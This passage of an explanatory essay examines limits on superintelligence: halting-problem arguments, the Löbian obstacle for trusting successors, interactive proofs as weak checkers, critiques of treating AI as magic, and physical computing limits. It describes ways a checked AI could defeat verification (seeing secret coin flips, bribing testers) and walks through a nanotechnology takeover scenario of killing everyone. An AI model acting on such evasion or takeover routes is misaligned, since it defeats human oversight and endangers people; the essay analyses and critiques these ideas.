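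- **Human-level:** whenever a human can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system, *A*, has to answer whether programs stop. It always finishes its work and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone then writes a program *G* that contains a copy of its own code and runs *A* on it. If *A* answers that *G* stops, *G* loops for ever; otherwise, *G* stops.

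If *A* answered that *G* stops, *G* would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate *A* therefore never gives that answer, so *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops. *A* cannot give the same answer without making it false, so people can solve a problem that *A* can't.

The proof works only for someone who trusts *A* not to make mistakes. Anyone who doubted this would have to allow that *A* might wrongly answer "stops" and send *G* into its loop. Someone who trusts *A* can predict one thing it will never do, even if it is far more capable than they are. They only need to know that *A* makes no mistakes, and don't have to reproduce its reasoning.

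Developers can't fix the problem by training a new version of *A* that handles *G* correctly, because someone can write another program around the new version. Relaxing the standard of accuracy doesn't help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that gives probabilities, which only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but the system always declines to answer when asked about it.

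A version of the result applies to programs with a time limit, so it doesn't depend on any of them running forever. Suppose the limit is the number of steps a computer takes in a year. People can prove in a few lines that a certain program will not stop within the limit, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" about that program unless it works on the question for almost the whole year.

This limits a superintelligence much less than it seems to. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system that fails on one problem of this kind is not human-level, even if it outperforms everyone at everything else. They acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve very many interesting problems. They also distinguish their argument from that of the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that Gödel's theorem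 shows human minds can do things no machine can.

In 1962 C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can correctly assert it, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than they are. *A* fails on *G* in much the same way.

### Trusting a successor

A system that improves itself has to predict a smarter system too. Before it hands over to its successor, it needs to know that the successor will pursue the same goal, but it can't work out in advance everything a smarter system will do. According to Arbital, it therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. It can rely only on general statements, such as "whatever the successor does will be safe".

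Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a system can keep a certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing its behaviour. He grants that people could in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a system now certified as safe will still be safe after its next change.

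The conclusion claims more than the theorem proves. CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues applies here too, because a system could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does with proofs of benefit. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice, and nobody knows how large it would be. But a system that relies on proof runs into another difficulty when its successor also relies on proof.

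Suppose the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve it, the original has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms and rules, the original seems to need only confidence in its own reasoning. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes this surprisingly hard to get. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". Löb's theorem is:

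If the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. The proof uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *P*".

1. If *S* is provable, the system can also prove that it is provable. Putting these together with the meaning of *S* gives a proof of *P*. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
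2. It proves □*P* → *P* by assumption, so it also proves □*S* → *P*.
3. That is exactly what *S* means, so the system has proved *S*.
4. Having proved *S*, it can prove □*S*. Together with step 2, this proves *P*.

Let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't even prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is one of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes Löb's result as a generalization of it.

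For the self-improving system, let *P* be "this action is safe". To trust its successor's proof of *P*, the original system must prove that if the successor can prove the action safe, then the action is safe. Since they share a proof system, that statement is □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, the original can prove it only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, but a smarter successor is useful because it will think of actions that the original hasn't. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

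The original agent can approve a weaker successor if it has an extra axiom stating that the successor's proof system is reliable. The successor lacks that axiom, so it can only approve something weaker still. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms could approve a chain of a hundred successors, but the last one couldn't approve any further successor.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent could avoid this problem by believing in its logic without making that belief part of the logic. It could then accept any proof in that logic, whoever supplied it. A reader replied that the logic and the belief together make a new, larger system, which justifies trust in the old logic but not in itself. If that is right, the agent can hand calculations to a program that uses the old logic, but it still can't approve an equal successor, which would have both the logic and the belief.

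### Tiling agents and logical induction

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors of the same design, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, such an agent trusts a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and their colleagues at MIRI found designs that avoid the obstacle in simple mathematical settings, but none that was satisfactory in general.

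Some agents of this kind trust their successors too easily. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do it at any time. It leaves the job to its successor because it has proved that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research plan by Soares and Fallenstein, lists reasoning about smarter successors next to the problem of logical uncertainty. The chess forecaster faces this second problem because he lacks the logical omniscience that ordinary probability theory assumes.

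In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues published a method for reasoners in this position, called logical induction. Their algorithm gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it as it finds more proofs. Each probability can be thought of as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a statement with a 70% probability has a 70-cent ticket. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

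Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that many desirable properties follow from this one condition. For example, if no fast method can find a pattern in certain far-off digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, long before it calculates those digits. It also learns to rely on its later beliefs. Roughly, if it expects to give a statement a high probability in the future, it gives the statement a high probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm never has to prove that all its later beliefs will be true.

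The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it is far too slow for practical use. It also forms beliefs without choosing actions, so it doesn't solve the problem of tiling agents. Trusting a different and more capable reasoner is harder still. Abram Demski is studying this problem by using one such algorithm to represent human scientific progress and a second to represent progress by AI, and asking when one should trust the other (MATS, *Abram Demski*).

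### A weak checker and a powerful prover

A weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one's claims by asking it questions, rather than relying only on its own reasoning or on trust. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.

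The best-known example, due to Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots can make them identical. Four dots joined in a row aren't isomorphic to one dot joined to three others. Both graphs have four dots and three lines, but only the second has a dot with three lines. Larger graphs may have no such obvious difference. If each graph has 100 dots, there are about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> ways to match them up, too many for the checker to try.

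Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The checker tests the claim like this:

1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started with.

If the claim is true, the relabelled graph is isomorphic to only one of the originals, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If the claim is false, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a superintelligence could only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Ten more rounds reduce that to about one in a billion.

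The checker doesn't need to know what the prover wants or how it tells the graphs apart. By the end she is almost certain that the graphs differ, but she has learned nothing about why. So people can sometimes rely on an answer even if they could never have followed the reasoning behind it.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that the method works for far more than graph problems. It lets a fast checker verify the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Such questions include which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Someone who plays Hex badly could become almost certain which side wins with perfect play and still be unable to find the winning moves.

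Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would then need its own supervisor. Shamir's result shows that, for many questions, a checker can be far weaker than the system whose answers it checks. This does not contradict Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, because no protocol of this kind can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.

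The coin flips have to stay secret. A prover that saw them through a camera, or worked out the pattern in a badly made random-number generator, could pass every round even if the two graphs were isomorphic. In the mathematical model, the prover can only answer messages. A real superintelligence might have other options, such as bribing whoever runs the test.

The question also has to be precise. The checker has complete descriptions of both graphs and an exact definition of "isomorphic", and she can set test questions whose answers she already knows. She can do none of this with the claim that a plan will be good for humanity, because nobody has defined "good for humanity" in terms a computer could check. Some useful claims are precise enough, such as that a program never writes outside its own part of a computer's memory, or that a theorem follows from certain axioms. Computers already check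 AI systems' proofs of such theorems.

For most other purposes, someone first has to replace the question they care about with an exact one, which may leave out something important. A superintelligence might prove beyond reasonable doubt that its new factory will kill nobody in the first year, and the proof would still hold even if the factory were going to poison everyone in the second.

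## When superintelligence is treated as magic

Many claims about superintelligence are too vague to prove or disprove. People often say, for example, that a superintelligence "would find a way", a claim that fits any outcome. Suppose a machine's owners lock its off switch in a safe, and a visitor tells them that the machine would find a way to get at it. If the safe is open the next morning, the visitor was right. If it is still shut, the visitor can say that the machine is waiting, or has copied itself elsewhere and no longer needs the switch, or wants its owners to think it can't open safes.

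Treating superintelligence as magic means assuming it can do anything, then using that assumption to predict or explain a particular outcome. The assumption gives no reason to expect one outcome more than another, because an agent that can do anything could bring about any of them.

Suppose exactly one of ten things will happen overnight. The visitor has no reason to favour any of them and gives each a 10% chance. An engineer gives a 90% chance to the machine talking the night guard into opening the safe, and about 1.1% to each of the other nine. If the guard opens the safe, the engineer gave the actual outcome nine times the probability the visitor did. If anything else happens, the visitor does better by the same factor. Because the visitor favours no outcome, they can do better than another forecaster only when that forecaster has favoured the wrong one.

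The visitor could repair the claim by naming the goal, the means, the time and the materials, and by saying what would show it to be false. For example, the claim "Within a week, using only email and $1,000, the machine will persuade a locksmith to open the safe" is false if no locksmith has opened the safe by the end of the week. This may be a poor forecast, but the owners can now argue with it, perhaps by pointing out that locksmiths ask for proof of ownership.

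A claim can leave out the method without appealing to magic. "Stockfish would find a way to beat me" doesn't name a single move, but a very long record of past games supports it, and one loss by Stockfish would count against it. Someone without such a record needs to describe a method, because otherwise nothing supports the claim.

### Genies, gods and cargo

Several critics have said that the whole idea of superintelligence is magical in this way. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared it to a genie, which is all-powerful and grants wishes so literally that people regret them. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), he called belief in such a machine a religion for people who would rather build God than start by believing in Him. The imagined AI has "all the attributes of God", since it knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or the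 Devil. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about but nobody can test it with present technology. Boing Boing was still recommending the talk in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, compared people waiting for a superhuman AI to islanders in Micronesia who saw aircraft drop supplies during the Second World War and prayed for the aircraft to return. He called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argued that no amount of thought about existing papers will reveal how a cell ages, because the data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they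 run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out.

In the same year François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He objected that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner "almost supernatural capabilities" to shape the world. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) described talk of a god-like AI as prophecy that serves the companies building it. He wrote that theorists of superintelligence preferred thought experiments to data and produced work that "read like medieval theology", though he granted that they had clarified some real questions about control and long-term risk. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* connects the same belief to investment. If a machine could "learn everything and do everything", building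 it would be the only scientific problem that mattered, because it would solve all the others.

The comparison with religion shows little by itself. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* points out that opponents of climate science call its researchers fanatics too. Cegłowski defends the comparison by imagining visitors in funny robes who give an unanswerable argument that a UFO is coming. He thinks it is reasonable to turn them away because they look like a cult, whatever they say. Doing so is a sensible protection against persuasive nonsense, but it would also mean rejecting a strange claim that was true. Cegłowski's own talk begins with physicists in 1945 asking whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, an apocalyptic-sounding question that they answered by calculating.

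Kelly's complaint about thinkism is much stronger, because he names what a superintelligence would lack: data, equipment and time. Anyone who says a machine would cure ageing in an afternoon has to explain which measurements it would use and who had already made them. Kelly thought a runaway superhuman AI was very unlikely but not impossible.

### A method nobody would recognise

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called Chollet's phrase about supernatural capabilities "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He accepted the word "magic" only for a relation between two levels of knowledge. In this sense, the world of 2017 had magic relative to 1517 because it could solve problems by methods that people in 1517 would not have recognised as solutions, even if the methods were fully described to them.

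His example is again the air conditioner. Its compressor squeezes a gas until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so the gas gives off heat outside and turns into liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a pipe at much lower pressure, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and absorbs heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know that pressure affects temperature would think it a mistake to cool a house with a machine that heats a gas.

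An agent is cognitively uncontainable, in the ordinary sense, when an observer cannot think of all its options. This is different from being unpredictable, although Yampolskiy uses the two terms for the same thing. The roll of a die is unpredictable even though anyone can list the six results. An agent also doesn't need superior intelligence to be uncontainable. Arbital notes that a fairly stupid program may surprise people simply because it searches among possibilities that they find hard to think about.

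Yudkowsky's "magic" means the same thing as the strong form. People cannot see in advance how the method would work, but they can still check the result. As the entry *Strong uncontainability* notes, someone in the tenth century who happened to imagine a perfect blueprint of an air conditioner would not expect it to work. But the same person could stand in the cooled room and agree that it was cool.

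Strong uncontainability also doesn't make an agent all-powerful. No agent can have it in every domain, the entry says, and tic-tac-toe played within the rules is again the exception. Arbital adds that extra intelligence may be useless when a problem gives no sign of progress until someone finds the whole answer. A combination lock with a billion codes is like this if wrong guesses reveal nothing. A superintelligence limited to turning the dial would have to try the codes one after another, as a thief would. (It might do better by charming the owner.)

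The better people understand a domain, the less often they should expect a superintelligence to surprise them in the strong sense. *Strong uncontainability* treats human psychology as a domain where surprises are likely, because much of it is unknown and past discoveries about how to exploit it were often surprising. The history of science also suggests caution, since people in the tenth century could not have guessed the limits of twentieth-century technology, and every generation may overrate its own knowledge of nature. But people understand chemistry well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, however clever the chemist.

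The words "with ordinary chemical reagents" are essential. Cegłowski imagines sending a modern textbook to Isaac Newton, who practised alchemy and would look first for the philosopher's stone. Newton would learn that people can now make gold from other metals by nuclear reactions, though the gold is radioactive. Cegłowski tells the story to show how little anyone yet understands about minds, but it also illustrates strong uncontainability. An alchemist could have been right that no chemical process makes gold and still wrong to conclude that nobody could ever make it.

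Yudkowsky's comparison between 1517 and 2017 is weakened by the fact that people in both years had the same kind of brain. Five centuries of experiments separated them, so the example supports Kelly's view that knowledge takes calendar time at least as well as it supports the power of intelligence. The comparison with chimpanzees avoids this objection, but it doesn't show that intelligence produces technology quickly, because humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built an air conditioner. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it. He gives the example of an AI that has to learn to control an octopus's body, and asks what it would matter if the learning took three days.

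### Good at more things, but not at everything

Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem as a reason to doubt that any mind could be good at everything. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, among all possible sequences of coin tosses, those that begin with a thousand heads continue with a tail exactly as often as with another head. If every sequence were equally likely, nobody could predict the next toss better than by guessing.

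The theorem does rule out a machine that is good at literally every possible problem. But as Yudkowsky points out, the real world contains patterns, and a real coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace uses this. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

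After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, whereas a rule that always gives 73% works for only one. But Laplace's rule doesn't capture the pattern in *HTTHTTHTT*, which a person spots at once. So one method can be far more general than another without being good at everything, and a superintelligence would only have to be more general than people.

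Kelly made a similar argument that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and humans might already be near the maximum. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's temperature is also finite, but a fireproof suit won't save anyone standing next to it, so a limit is only useful to the argument if someone can say how high it is.

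### People who already seem magical

Expertium, in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, argues that human beings already do things that many readers would have put beyond any machine. The essay gives five examples:

- Trevor Rainbolt recognised Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky and Jordan from a piece of pavement.
- Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows.
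- Magnus Carlsen played ten people at chess while blindfolded.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the telephone.

Readers of the essay argued that most of these feats are less impressive than they look. Guzmán's brother ran the business while he was in prison, and associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. The Rainbolt video is a selection of his best guesses, and he says he built the skill through practice. Strong chess players find blindfold play easier than outsiders suppose. Surrounded bank robbers are usually better off surrendering, so Voss was persuading them to act in their own interest. One reader added that a camera can replace Wiltshire's memory and a chess program can replace Carlsen, but owning both would not make anyone a ruler.

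The objections are fair, and Guzmán's case is better evidence for the power of money than of intelligence. But the ordinary causes they cite, such as practice, connections and careful selection, support the point of the examples. People called the feats impossible because they didn't know how anyone could do them. Another reader noted that each of these people has one such skill, while a machine might have all of them at once and run as many copies. That would make it formidable, but the examples don't show which skills give power over other people.

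### What nobody can picture

The opposite error is to assume that something is impossible because we cannot picture it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, because he could not imagine a way to get a sample. Within twenty-five years Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from dark lines in its light.

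The failure of one method doesn't show that every other method will fail. Cegłowski makes this point when he sets out the case he is going to attack. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, he says, but motorcycles do, and evolution had no direct way of producing one. He concludes that there is no reason in advance to think human intelligence is near the limit. Some of his later examples are less careful. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and that emus defeated Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s. But cat owners get cats into carriers every day with a towel or a piece of chicken, and after the soldiers failed, bounty hunters killed emus by the tens of thousands.

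Chollet argued that if intelligence brought power, people with very high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences among them can't show how far minds in general may differ. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but nobody should have concluded from this that humans would not reach the Moon. He suggests testing any argument that superhuman intelligence is impossible by asking why it doesn't also prove that humans can't greatly outdo chimpanzees.

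People who believe in magic and people who make Comte's mistake both treat their own failure to imagine something as evidence about what the machine can do. Failing to think of a method is good evidence that none exists only when the observer can search nearly all the possibilities, as in tic-tac-toe. In biology or politics it is weak evidence, though it counts for more if many people with good reasons to find a method have looked and failed.

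### Vinge's conjecture

In his 1998 replies, Vinge recalled once suggesting, either himself or through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and somebody could objectively measure success. The next question was, "So, what do you do after that, Human?"

This is a better claim than "it can do anything", because it says which goals it covers and a single exception would refute it. Arithmetic supplies one immediately: nobody will ever find two odd whole numbers with an odd sum, though a child can state the goal and check any answer. Michael Nielsen had offered more interesting exceptions in his own contribution to the exchange:

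- Relativity appears to forbid signals faster than light, since they would allow messages into the past. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so nobody could send a question there and have a reply within a year.
- Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies any unknown quantum state exactly.
- No algorithm can sort all topological spaces, which are very general kinds of shape, into those that are really the same and those that are not.
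- Some questions about logic circuits are easy to state but take impossibly long to answer when a short description stands for an enormous circuit. Nielsen said that mathematicians had proved this even for quantum computers. In 1998 they had proved it only for ordinary ones, although most specialists expected it to hold for both.

Vinge agreed that Nielsen's examples were good ones of clear goals that nobody could attain, but insisted that extreme successes were still possible. Nielsen drew a further lesson from the rule against copying an unknown quantum state, which physicists proved in 1982 using only facts known since the 1920s. He concluded that people can discover limits on future technology without new experiments and without any idea of what the technology will look like.

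In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how often researchers in his field can state a problem perfectly and know exactly what would count as a solution, but have no clue how to find one. A measurable goal may therefore not be attainable. His observation is weaker evidence against Vinge than Nielsen's examples are, because a superintelligence may be able to solve problems that people can't.

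One could rescue the conjecture by restricting it to goals that mathematics and physics allow. It would then mean that a superintelligence never fails for lack of intelligence. But if a machine failed, a believer could always reply that the goal must have been impossible, and the claim would again fit every outcome. To avoid this, a believer could choose goals known to be possible because they already happen in nature. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves from common materials, so physics allows tiny machines that do so.

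### Testing a takeover story

Four questions help to tell an argument about great capability from an appeal to magic:

1. What is supposed to happen, and by when?
2. What would the agent use, and where would it get it?
3. What would the person making the claim accept as evidence against it?
4. If one step turns out not to work, does that person become less confident?

Yudkowsky's stories about nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules, are a good test case. Arbital suggests that a powerful enough AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. In the best-known version, the AI orders proteins by email and gets somebody to mix them. The proteins form tiny machines, which build tougher ones called "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment.

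The story does well on the result, the time and the starting materials. It also breaks into three steps that people can examine separately. The AI must predict the shapes of proteins, design new ones, and use those to build machinery better than anything alive. In 2017 Yudkowsky listed protein folding among the problems a superintelligence might solve. AlphaFold has since solved much of that problem without being generally intelligent, and biochemists now design new proteins routinely. The first two steps have turned out to be ordinary science, so the story's plausibility depends mostly on the third, building the machinery.

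titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, examined that step. titotal, who simulates matter at this scale for a living, asked the physicist Philip Moriarty about attempts to build diamond structures by placing atoms one at a time. The investigation covered how far that research had got, what had obstructed it, and how much machine learning might speed it up. titotal also traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a Twitter post of September 2021 and suspected that Yudkowsky had made it up to make the idea more vivid. An invented name makes a claim harder to check, because no research exists under that name.

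Other people have argued about the machinery in equally concrete terms. Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wants to build nanofactories, describes one that might fit on a desk and would need electricity, a cooling system, and natural gas or a similar feedstock. A critic can ask where a microbe-sized version would get each of these. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another, and that a machine made of rare elements would run out of them. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron. The essay also reports a complaint from the other side that the chemist Richard Smalley refuted an unworkable design he had invented himself, instead of the one the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed.

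One critic of titotal's investigation said that its evidence had no bearing on the real disagreement. titotal replied that it was meant to test only one method, not to debunk AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky offers the story as a minimum, something a superintelligence could do if it found nothing better. The failure of this method is therefore relevant, but it doesn't show that all other methods would fail.

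Suppose someone thinks an AI could defeat humanity by any of five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If a critic shows that one route is impossible, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. Someone whose estimate stays at 67% wasn't relying on the five routes and has to say what else supports it. Yudkowsky could point to the record of more capable minds beating less capable ones, from chess to humans' dominance over other apes. That record is a reason to think some method may exist, but not a reason to think it would take only 72 hours.

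## Physical, data and computing limits on any intelligence

Anyone who sends a question to Proxima Centauri has to wait at least 8.4 years for the answer, however clever they are. We can be sure this applies to a superintelligence without knowing its goal, its design or how it thinks. Other such limits come from the physics of computers, from mathematics and from gaps in the available evidence. Some are so far beyond present technology that they rule out very little. Others already hold back human experts, and extra intelligence alone would not remove them.

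### Light, heat and energy

No signal travels faster than light, so a computer needs time to combine results from its different parts. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, completes 1.83 billion cycles a second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Light would take about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is more than 120 million cycles. A machine spread across the planet could do a huge amount of work in each place, but it could not often combine the results from all of them.

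Physical limits are still far above what the brain achieves. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the width of a small country could in principle send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

Computers also produce heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces some. When a computer resets a bit to 0, it destroys the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that this information has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it warms them. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

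*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. According to Ho and his co-authors, a modern chip uses around 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, about 50 million times as much. An operation may erase many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would still be using about 50,000 times the minimum.

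Conventional chips can't get close to Landauer's limit. Storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy. Even an operation on 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible conventional chip would be about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, though they aimed only to get within a factor of ten. The efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the estimated maximum in the 2040s.

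Designers could reduce a computer's energy use further by erasing less information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so the gate loses information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes them as the only way round Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A reversible computer would still produce some heat, because it would have to erase its errors.

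Energy limits speed as well. A computer carries out a step by changing from one physical state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the change. The more energy the computer has, the shorter that time is. Lloyd used this to show that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

2*E* / *πħ*

operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Sharing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

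Lloyd stressed that engineers may never reach this limit. The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Clearing its errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second.

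For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 10<sup>19</sup> switches a second.

| Quantity | Chips of about 2023 | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> J per 16-bit operation | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J per erased bit | 50 million times |
| Efficiency of conventional chips (4-bit operations per joule) | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 200 times |
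| Steps per second, ordinary matter | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> times |
| Steps per second, all mass used as energy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | More than 10<sup>31</sup> times |

A machine could be far more capable than every human without coming near most of these limits, so they are almost no help in picturing one. But they do rule out a machine that thinks infinitely fast or solves every problem by trying all possible answers.

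### Problems too large for any computer

No program, however fast, can solve the halting problem for every program. Other problems are solvable in principle but would take too long. Suppose a combination lock gives no hints and its code is 1,000 binary digits long. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible codes, and an ordinary computer would have to try half of them on average. A quantum computer could use fewer steps, but Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that it would still need close to the square root of the number of possible codes, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> steps. At Lloyd's maximum speed, a one-kilogram computer would take about 10<sup>92</sup> years to perform that many steps, unless it could learn the code without guessing.

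Problems with more structure can also be hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that when chess is extended to larger boards with more pieces, the time needed to work out who can force a win in the hardest positions grows exponentially with the size of the board. No future program can avoid this. But the theorem is about perfect play on very large boards, and the chess program Stockfish doesn't have to play perfectly to beat every human player on an ordinary one.

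Approximate answers are often good enough outside games too. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet people have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

Many of the limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures, which are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than proofs are. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secret if the sender scrambles it with a random key that is as long as the message and never used again. Someone who intercepts the letters QXKZB can find one key that turns them into HELLO and another that turns them into LATER, with no reason to prefer either. From the scrambled text alone, even a superintelligence could learn only the length of the message. The security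 of bank encryption, however, depends on conjectures that certain calculations take too long. If a superintelligence broke that encryption, it would refute a conjecture but contradict no proof.

In 2026 two well-known conjectures about how many steps a computation needs turned out to be false. Computer scientists had assumed since the 1990s that checking whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps in the worst case (the 3SUM hypothesis). They had also assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska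 Williams the same month, the proof first came from an internal Anthropic model.

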